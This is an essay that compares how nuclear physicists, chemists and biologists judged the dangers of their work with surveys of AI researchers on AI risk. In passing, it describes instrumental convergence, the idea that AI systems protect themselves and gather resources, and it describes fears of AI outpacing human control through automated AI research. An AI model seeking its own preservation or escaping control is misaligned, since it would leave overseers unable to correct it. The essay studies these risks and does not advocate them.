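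Hans Bethe's strongest statement is *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, which he wrote in 1954 and published in 1982 after the government declassified it. He called the development of the hydrogen bomb a calamity. He wrote that he had cooperated because anyone in a race must try to win it, although one can try to prevent the race. He could never understand anyone's enthusiasm for the project, and he compared some eager colleagues to the Germans who cheered unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, which brought the United States into the war against them.

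An argument Bethe makes in the same article weakens his justification. He imagined that in 1954 the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and the United States did not. Using published figures that he could neither confirm nor deny, he reckoned that the Americans could still have dropped a thousand large atomic bombs on Soviet targets, so their position would have been tenable. If that is right, the United States did not have to win the race to be safe. Bethe could reply that he was glad of the advantage even if it was not essential, but that is a weaker reason for helping to build something he thought a calamity.

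*Bethe, Hans*, an encyclopedia entry by Briggle, quotes Bethe's later remarks. In 1968 he argued that someone else would have worked on the bomb if he had not, and said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. In 1983 he said that refusing would have saved only his own soul. He also believed that scientists who work on weapons earn the right to be heard about what to do with them. In 1995, at 89, he called on scientists everywhere to stop developing weapons of mass destruction.

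His reasons for working changed as the work went on, which may be a sign that he chose them to fit the work. But the situation did change in 1951, and several reasons can be true at once. For AI builders, the important point is that his opinion of the danger hardly changed. After more than thirty years as a consultant to the laboratory that made the bomb, he still thought it should never have existed. So a long career on a dangerous technology does not have to lower a person's estimate of the danger, at least when nobody can seriously dispute the danger.

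### A story that formed overnight

Most of these accounts come from years after the event, but British intelligence recorded one group of German physicists as they worked out an explanation of their own conduct. From July 1945 the British held ten scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge with hidden microphones. When one of them wondered whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed at the idea.

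On the evening of 6 August the interned German physicists heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it was an atomic bomb. Within hours von Weizsäcker suggested that the Germans had failed because the physicists had, on principle, not really wanted to succeed. Hahn replied that he did not believe this, though he was glad they had failed. Erich Bagge, a younger colleague, also objected to von Weizsäcker speaking for all of them. Over the next few days the group agreed on a written statement that emphasised their work on a reactor as a source of energy. Max von Laue, an opponent of the Nazis who was interned with them, wrote in 1959 that the group, led by von Weizsäcker, had developed a version of events in their conversations at the house, and that he had not heard anyone raise an ethical point of view.

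The news had hurt them because it exposed them as less successful than their rivals and reminded them that they had been working for Hitler. Claiming that they had not wanted to succeed dealt with both problems. This looks very much like dissonance reduction about their own past conduct rather than about the danger of the bomb, which was not in question.

Historians disagree about how much of the story was true. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argued that Heisenberg deliberately discouraged the German government from trying to build a bomb. Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), argued that Heisenberg misunderstood the physics, thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, and found a moral explanation afterwards. The transcripts give Rose some support, since Heisenberg struggled that first evening to explain how the Americans had done it. He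 worked out a much better answer within about a week, which Powers's side can take as a sign that he had known more than he let on. Mark Walker, another historian of the German project, has stressed that the army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. If so, the scientists never had to choose between building one and refusing, and it would be wrong to describe them as heroes or villains for that choice.

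The British kept only selected passages of the conversations, mostly in English translation, and reused the recording discs. Still, the transcripts record the disagreement of the first evening, which a memoir by von Weizsäcker would probably have left out. They also show that people can settle on a convenient account within a day, so a document can be unreliable even if it was written soon after the event.

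### Learning to believe in deterrence

Most weapons scientists did not agonise in public as Bethe and Oppenheimer did. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had previously campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted to know how these scientists thought about their work. *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes his fieldwork in the late 1980s among scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two places where the United States designed its nuclear weapons. Because he could not enter the secret parts of the laboratory, he lived in the town, shared houses with employees, went to their churches and social events, and interviewed them at length. He also studied the protesters who opposed the laboratory.

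Gusterson found that nuclear weapons scientists knew perfectly well what the weapons did, although many protesters assumed they were in denial and some psychiatrists had offered theories of numbing to explain how they could do the job. The scientists included liberals and churchgoers as well as conservatives, and many had thought about the ethics of the job before they took it. They shared a belief that the weapons existed to prevent war by deterring other countries, so designing them well helped to ensure that nobody would ever use them. They therefore saw the work as ethical, and some thought it more ethical than making conventional weapons, which armies actually use.

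Gusterson argued that people learned this belief, or became much more confident in it, as they became members of the laboratory. They obtained security clearances, learned to keep secrets from their families, and worked their way up to responsibility for a nuclear test, which he compared to a rite of initiation. A successful test also made them feel mastery over the weapons, which made it easier to trust that people could control them.

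If he was right, the institution gave the scientists a ready-made justification when they arrived, so they did not each have to invent one to relieve their own discomfort. Experiments on dissonance would miss this because they test one person at a time, usually for less than an hour.

A belief can be socially learned and still be correct, as when physicists learn quantum mechanics from their teachers and colleagues. Bethe, who had no wish to excuse the arms race, agreed in his 1982 interview that nuclear weapons make sense only as a safeguard against other nuclear weapons, and he endorsed a colleague's remark that mutual deterrence was a fact of life. Showing that the laboratory distorted its scientists' judgement would require finding that they kept believing in deterrence despite evidence, such as a record of near misses, that would have shaken an outsider. Gusterson's interviews could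 not settle that. They also could not fully separate the effect of working at Livermore from the effect of choosing to go there, because people who rejected deterrence would seldom apply.

His method may be more useful than his conclusion for studying people who build AI. An observer could interview new recruits to a frontier AI company before they start and again two years later, to see whether their reasons for doing the work have become more alike.

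### The people who left no memoirs

Szilard, Teller, Oppenheimer and Bethe were famous, partly because they had strong opinions and access to governments, so they are well documented. A junior chemist at Chicago had neither, and her silence could mean agreement, fear or lack of interest. Most of the petition's signers were also little known. Officials later drew up lists of the signers, marking each as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noting when their employment on the project had ended. The archivist Gene Dannen, who published the petition, thinks it reasonable to conclude that the officials meant to retaliate.

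In July 1945 the managers of the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists on how the United States should use the bomb against Japan. Only 15% chose whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a chance to surrender, and 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. The wording was loose enough that some officials could count Hiroshima as a military demonstration. Even so, the poll makes it hard to believe Rotblat's claim that most scientists had no scruples, at least in Chicago.

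Ordinary scientists left Los Alamos in large numbers after the war, and the theoretical division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946. According to Bethe, most of them felt that they had done their duty and wanted to go back to teaching and research that was not secret, so their departure doesn't show that they had recoiled from what they had built. Many agreed to return part-time within a few years, after the Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy. When Bethe visited the laboratory in April 1950 and defended the committee's case against the hydrogen bomb, he met almost universal hostility from staff who were enthusiastic about the project and working at high speed.

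## What did chemists and biologists do when their own fields proved dangerous?

Unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, chemists and biologists have mostly found danger in work they meant to be useful, and an honest expert could doubt that danger for years. Their situation is therefore closer to that of AI builders. Some defended a poison for forty years, while others stopped their own experiments before anyone was harmed.

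### Lead in petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, the mistimed burning of fuel that wastes power. The discovery established his reputation. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and Midgley became a vice-president.

Midgley already had good evidence that the lead additive in gasoline was poisonous. Chemists had known this for decades, and in early 1923 he went to Florida to recover from lead poisoning he got at work. In October 1924, workers handling the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell violently ill. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Within days, Midgley washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters, breathed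 its vapour for about a minute, and said he could do this every day without harm.

After Florida, he almost certainly did not think the substance was harmless. He may have thought only careless people were at risk. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the lead industry blamed the sick workers for not following good practice. Or he may have been protecting a product. The stunt is better evidence of what he wanted the public to believe than of what he believed himself.

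The danger to the public was a separate question, because city dwellers would breathe small amounts of lead for decades instead of large amounts for a few weeks. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in April 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The company suspended sales, and federal officials held a hearing that May. The surgeon general then appointed an expert committee, which reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban but wanted further study. Sales resumed, and at that point a reasonable person could still doubt that exhaust fumes would harm the public.

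Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati, began studying the poisonings for General Motors in 1924. He became Ethyl's medical director, and the industry paid for his laboratory. At the 1925 hearing he promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. But the industry was the main funder of research on lead and health, so the people best placed to find the danger worked for the companies selling the product.

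Kehoe argued that everyone has some lead in their body naturally and that small amounts do no harm. In the 1930s he found lead in Mexican farmers who lived far from any traffic and took this as support, although the lead could have come from the glazed pottery they ate from. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that the average American carried about a hundred times the natural amount. When the journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, he called its reasoning naive but recommended publishing it so that others could refute it. Kehoe probably believed what he said, because if he had known he was wrong, he would have had good reason to block the paper.

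That makes him a better example of motivated reasoning than Midgley, and possibly the best in these cases. But his salary, laboratory and reputation all depended on the same conclusion, so his professional identity may have had little to do with his reasoning. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of industrial pollution, describes many of the people who enabled polluters as intelligent and often well-meaning scientists who thought they knew best how to manage the problem.

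Neither man suffered much for his position. Midgley was president of the American Chemical Society when he died in 1944. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year. The industry had by then fended off limits on lead for half a century, even though refiners could have prevented knock by making higher-octane petrol. Lead from petrol lowered children's intelligence and caused millions of premature deaths worldwide. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

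### A pause on gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to other DNA. He would then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape and spread the tumour genes. Berg disagreed at first, then asked around. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes his surprise when Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had no comment. Berg's laboratory made the combined molecule, the first recombinant DNA, in 1972, but he put off inserting it into the bacteria.

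Nobody had fallen ill, and nobody knew whether the method could make anyone ill. The people who worried were mostly those who wanted to use it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that the signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen. They had recently invented the practical way of copying genes in bacteria, so they were asking for limits on their own invention.

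Some biologists called for caution but still wanted to do the research. Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, two European biologists who planned to use the technique, heard about the letter before it appeared. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, they and ten others wrote to the European Molecular Biology Organization to ask for an urgent review of the hazards and for special laboratories where the risky work could be done.

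In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. US officials turned these into formal guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years as the experiments proved much safer than people had feared. The pause had delayed the scientists' work by some months. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980, and Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. If these insiders misjudged the danger, they overestimated it, whereas people accuse AI builders of underestimating it.

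Critics have objected that the scientists kept the decision for themselves. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. Cobb points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have raised the question of what armies might do with the method. The public was already debating the genetic engineering of human beings, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, but the meeting concentrated on laboratory safety.

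Berg and his colleagues were frank about a hazard they knew how to manage with better laboratories, but left off the agenda those that might have led outsiders to ask whether the work should happen at all. In their defence, 140 scientists could probably have agreed only on a narrow agenda in four days. AI builders who talk openly about faults they can engineer away may be doing the same thing, and their openness is little evidence of how they would respond to an argument for stopping.

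### Bird flu in ferrets

In the early 2000s the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo wanted to know which genetic changes would let it spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. Both were established flu researchers, and the US National Institutes of Health funded both projects. Fouchier altered the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret, because ferrets catch flu much as people do, until it could spread between them through the air.

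According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid" when he announced it at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Doherty and Thomas (2012), in *Dangerous for ferrets*, recall that the experiment was the talk of the meeting, but not because anyone there was worried about safety. But in December 2011 a board that advised the US government on biosecurity asked the two teams to remove key details from their papers, in case someone used them to make a weapon.

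In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. In the same statement, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they defended the safety and importance of the work. The pause lasted a year, during which the board changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts and both papers appeared in full. Unlike Berg, the flu researchers had already done the experiment when they stopped, and they were waiting for public anger to subside as much as for new evidence.

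Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, was a leading critic. He argued that an escaped virus could start a pandemic and that scientists could learn most of what they needed in safer ways, such as studying single proteins from the virus. In 2014 he and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used records of infections in American laboratories to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They thought the worst such pandemic might kill 1.4 billion people. Multiplying that toll by the higher probability gives an average of 1.4 million deaths for each year of work.

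Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a rate more than three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch's range. He started from a lower rate of accidents and then took account of precautions such as vaccinated staff, protective suits and drugs that worked against the virus. If three precautions each fail one time in a hundred, independently of each other, all three fail together only once in a million. But sending the wrong sample to a laboratory that takes none of the precautions defeats all three at once. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally sent another laboratory a sample of mild flu virus that contained H5N1.

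Lipsitch's side has the stronger argument, because an estimate as small as Fouchier's holds only if nobody makes a mistake that the calculation left out. It is harder to say whether Fouchier's career made him trust his precautions too much, since he knew his laboratory better than Lipsitch did but also had more reason to think well of it.

Outsiders then took over the decision. The US government stopped funding such experiments in October 2014, allowed them again under review in 2017, and suspended them once more in 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that makes a pathogen spread more easily or infect new hosts, if it could do serious harm to society. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict.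 It adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the government should spend money on safer facilities instead of risking a ban on useful research.

### Mirror life

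Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life uses only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism with every such molecule reversed. The Harvard geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis promoted the idea in their book *Regenesis*. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, they thought mirror organisms would be safe to work with because the organisms would not interact with ordinary life.

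In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave four researchers $4 million to find out whether they could make a mirror cell. One of them was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had recently started her own laboratory. In *Don't Make Mirror Life*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said that she had been so excited about the applications that she was perhaps "trying not to think too hard about the possible downsides". She was describing motivated reasoning in herself, though only after she had changed her mind.

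Adamala changed her mind gradually, as she talked to biosecurity specialists and learned more about how nature keeps organisms in check. The feature that Church and Regis had found reassuring was the problem, because viruses and predators might be unable to attack a mirror bacterium and human immune systems might barely respond to it, leaving nothing to stop it from spreading. Adamala and her colleagues asked immunologists and ecologists to prove this argument wrong. None could, she says, and several became co-authors. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* that nobody should make mirror life unless new evidence showed it to be safe. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of them wrote that calling for a ban "is not something that we do often or lightly".

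Officials responded quickly. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to make mirror life. The 2026 US policy bans federal funding for it but does not yet cover private money. Advisers to the United Nations warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already made several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no group known to be working on a whole organism, which experts thought was 10 to 30 years away.

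Some scientists disagree. The chemist David Perrin told AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, that the *Science* article overstated the danger and should have said more about how the immune system and existing drugs might cope. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, thinks people exaggerate the risks. Sven Klussmann, who founded a company to develop drugs from mirror-image molecules, accepts that the risks are worth considering but said "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. Zhu and Klussmann had more to lose from restrictions than most of the 38, but they also know the chemistry well. Adamala has said that nobody she approached refused to join. She acknowledged that her group may have approached only people they expected to be reasonable, so her search for someone to prove her wrong was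 a weaker test than it sounds.

The dispute may last a long time, because testing the question directly would require making the organism. *Microbial Primer*, a review of mirror bacteria, suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients instead, which would give some idea of how mirror bacteria would cope in the wild.

### What went with speaking up

| Case | What the scientists had invested | Evidence of danger at the time | Who raised the alarm | What the insiders did | What it cost |
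|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, from 1921 | A profitable product, salaries, a laboratory | Workers' deaths in 1924; harm to the public unclear for decades | Scientists outside the industry | Defended the product | Little for the insiders; millions of early deaths |
| Recombinant DNA, 1971–1975 | A new method they all wanted to use | Hypothetical | The scientists themselves | Paused, then resumed under rules | Some months' delay |
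| H5N1 in ferrets, from 2011 | Long careers and government grants | The virus spread between ferrets; the chance of escape was in dispute | Biosecurity advisers and epidemiologists | Paused for a year while defending the work | Delays, then funding bans |
| Mirror life, from 2019 | A few grants, some of them early in a career | Inferred from mirror-image molecules | People who had worked towards it | Mostly stopped, and asked others to stop | One line of research |

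Insiders resisted most where the evidence of harm was clearest. Five men had died at Bayway when Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters, whereas nobody had been hurt by recombinant DNA or mirror life when scientists called for limits on them. Stronger evidence alone may therefore do less to change AI builders' minds than people hope.

Having other work to turn to probably matters more. Adamala still builds synthetic cells from ordinary molecules, Berg gave up only one kind of experiment for a while, and Rotblat had medical physics to go to when he left the bomb project. Kehoe had a single subject, so if he was wrong about it, he had been wrong for his whole career.

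Adamala also stresses timing and money. Nobody had earned billions from mirror life, and she expects it to be much harder to persuade people to restrain a technology that already pays them. She thinks scientists should not develop human embryo editing, for example, but doubts she could resist using it for her own children if it existed. An early warning can't be enough by itself, though, because Midgley was warned before leaded petrol was widely on sale. Money may not be decisive either, since Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method a few months after the two men signed Berg's letter.

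Sharing the responsibility helped too. When everyone pauses together, no one loses a discovery to a rival or has to accuse their colleagues alone. But the flu researchers also acted together, and used their joint statement to defend the work.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, especially when mirror life had all of them and leaded petrol had almost none. The cases are also famous ones chosen because they turned out differently, so they are not a representative sample. Scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous project left little trace, and so did those who raised an alarm that everyone ignored. A fairer test would start from a list of hazards that regulators later confirmed, and record for each one when people in the field first spoke up and what they stood to lose.

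AI meets some of these conditions but not others. Its builders can move to safety research or to other kinds of software, and more than a thousand of them have signed a joint warning. But they are speaking up late, about products that already earn a lot of money, and Adamala thinks it will be much harder in AI to separate the dangerous part of the work from the rest.

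## What do surveys and interviews with AI researchers show?

Several teams have asked AI researchers directly what they think about the danger of AI. The answers make it hard to claim that the field as a whole denies the danger, but they are much less useful for judging whether a career in AI makes people underestimate it.

### More hopeful than the public

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers in an online archive since 2020 and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

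Among these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater, against 28% of the public. About 15% of the public gave neither answer. Among people who took a view, the gap is a little smaller, with about 91% of researchers and 67% of the public thinking the benefits outweigh or balance the risks.

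People who think a technology is harmful seldom choose to work on it, so this gap between researchers and the public would probably exist even if working on AI never changed anyone's mind. The two groups also differ mostly in their views of AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups put the same three harms at the top: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

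Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard found something similar in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. AI scientists as a group therefore seem willing to acknowledge danger, although the risks they had in mind may not have included extinction.

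The result is compatible with dissonance theory, because people can ease a conflict by finding more reasons to do their work as well as by doubting the harm. Builders who admit the risks may still have talked themselves into an inflated view of the benefits, or they may know more than the public about what AI can do for medicine.

### Three per cent or five per cent

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3.4% named extinction or a similar catastrophe. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Some other answers were related to extinction risk, such as the difficulty of keeping AI under human control (4.0%), but including all of them brings the total to at most about 10%.

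*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Both results could be true of the same people. Someone may be certain that AI will spread disinformation and also think there is a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. She may well name disinformation as her main worry because she sees it every day. Few people choose their worries by multiplying each harm by its probability. If she did, she would probably name extinction, since a 5% chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million deaths on average.

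O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question Grace's team asked treats AI researchers as if expertise in AI let them predict catastrophes, that requiring a number hides how uncertain the researchers are, and that the organisation behind the survey has a special interest in existential risk. Grace and colleagues concede part of this, writing that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that small changes in wording can produce large changes in the answers.

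Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, but 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe. The specific version presumably got a higher estimate because it is easier to picture. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

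Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% when asked an adapted version of Grace's question before the event began. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, picked from fixed ranges instead of writing in a number, and answered more than two years after Grace's respondents.

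So the exact figure of 5% deserves little weight. A more informative result is that, across four differently worded questions, between 38% and 51% of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The 3.4% figure also has weaknesses. The question allowed respondents to name only one worry, which favours common harms over unlikely ones. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in a department that studies science and society, use the result to argue that policymakers should concentrate on present problems. Only about 5% of the people they invited completed the survey, compared with 15% for Grace's team, which offered $50 and described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting only worried people.

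In one of Grace's lesser-known results, which bears more directly on identity, about 55% of the 671 researchers who received the question said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can believe this and still think the danger is real, but the belief is comfortable for people building AI because it lets them treat most critics as people who don't understand their work.

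### People who had not met the argument

Some people who build AI may also be unworried because they have never come across the case for worry. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. He asked how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Much of the argument for extinction risk rests on this idea, but 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

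People who knew the term were less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some respondents may also have known the idea without knowing its name.

Ignorance is an alternative explanation to motivated reasoning, because someone who has not met an argument cannot be resisting it. But ignorance can itself be motivated, since people may avoid reading about a subject that makes them uneasy. Field's survey included a small experiment that might have helped tell the two apart. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

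Field thinks participants may have been defensive. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also had no comparison group of people outside AI, so even a clear failure to persuade would not have shown that AI builders are harder to persuade than other people.

### "Boring and distressing"

Interviews can draw out answers that don't fit on a survey form. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed fifteen researchers at length. The researchers came from universities, companies and civil society, and roughly half worked on AI and half on biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their field, and most lived in the United States. Nathan and Hyams submitted the paper in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

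Nathan and Hyams were struck most by an "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in finding out how things work and building them. One senior AI researcher said that people like him were curious about what thinking is and did not care much about applications. Another wished he lived in a world where he never had to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". Nathan and Hyams suggest that curiosity grows with feedback, and that scientists get much more feedback from doing science than from arguing about how to govern it.

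Someone who avoids a subject out of boredom need not feel threatened by it. Interest also mattered to Rotblat's colleagues on the bomb project, who gave curiosity as their main reason for carrying on. Distress, by contrast, suggests that the subject touches something the person cares about. Either way, a person who avoids the subject may underrate the danger without judging any evidence unfairly. If he estimated the risk at 2% years ago and has avoided the subject since, his estimate will still be 2% however much the evidence has changed.

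Many interviewees described their colleagues as uninterested in the consequences of their work and themselves as exceptions. One computer scientist said that others in the field knew someone would have to build institutions to control AI but thought of it as "somebody else's job". Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, so each wrongly feels alone. Alternatively, they may have interviewed the unusual few who do care. If scientists do misjudge each other, identity-protective cognition could keep a laboratory quiet about a danger that most of its members privately take seriously.

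The interviewees also tended to find fault with neighbouring fields. A researcher who had watched the makers of synthetic DNA develop safety rules was "amazed" that protein designers had none. We would expect this if people see the dangers of other people's work more easily than those of their own. But the researcher may have been right about protein design, and had good reason to think DNA synthesis was better regulated.

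### Inside the companies

Staff at frontier AI companies, whose views matter most here, rarely appear in the data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk over several rounds, and only nine reported working at such a company. In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often that work is cited. Surveys therefore tend to miss both company researchers and the most eminent ones.

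In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, including seven who worked at frontier AI companies and four who had left them, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty called the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over designing better AI systems, one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They mainly feared that it would make every other danger worse and advance AI faster than people could understand or control it.

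The less worried participants were mostly academics, and university researchers were more likely to expect major technical obstacles. Company researchers said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One participant said an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If people adjust their opinions to keep their colleagues' respect, the pressure to dismiss the danger may be strongest at universities.

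Another explanation, from company researchers, was that they had watched the models improve from the inside and seen earlier objections turn out false. Others pointed out that people who believe strongly in AI's potential tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do.

Professional pride could also explain it. The idea that AI will soon design its own successors is alarming, but a researcher who believes it can see her job as one of the most important in history, and she doesn't have to consider that her work might be worthless. Professional identity could therefore raise builders' estimates of AI's power, and somewhat raise their estimates of its danger. Kehoe, who defended leaded petrol, had no similar reason to accept that his product was dangerous, because lead poisoning did not make petrol more impressive.

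The figure of 20 in 25 can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through workshops on self-improving AI and a training programme for AI safety researchers.

### The certainty trough

Drawing on the history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people who make a technology are often less sure of it than the people who rely on it. Engineers who built and tested the guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind a figure for a missile's accuracy. Officials committed to the missile programme had only the figure, and they trusted it. Opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons distrusted it most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the committed users fall in a dip between the makers and the outsiders, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

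If this holds for AI, managers, investors and enthusiastic customers would be more confident than builders. Builders see the failed training runs and the odd behaviour nobody can explain, which ought to make it harder for them than for investors to believe everything is under control.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and conclude that in AI, too, "distance lends enchantment". Their survey gives this little support, because it compared researchers with the general public, who are much further from the technology and much less enchanted with it. A proper test would need committed users, such as executives who have staked their firms on AI products. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also don't fit the idea well, since they work with the strongest models and were surer than the academics about where AI is heading. Academics without access to those models might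 fit better, if they count as MacKenzie's sceptical outsiders.

Being unsure about a technology is also different from being worried about it. An engineer has reason to worry if she doubts that her model will follow instructions, but less reason if she doubts that it will ever be capable enough to threaten anyone.

### Employer, seniority and belief

If a career in AI makes people discount its dangers, researchers with more years in the field and a bigger reputation should, on average, rate the danger lower than equally knowledgeable newcomers. People who build frontier models should also rate it lower than equally knowledgeable people whose work has little to do with those models, such as a professor who uses small models to study birdsong. The table shows how far the available data test these predictions.

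| Study and date of data | Company compared with university researchers | Seniority |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Same median estimate of extinction or disempowerment, 5% | Years in the field and citations made no significant difference to when people expected human-level AI; no result for extinction |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Company researchers agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI's risks | No comparison |
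| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published 2025 | Company researchers agreed slightly more that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale) | Data on years of experience, but no comparison with concern |
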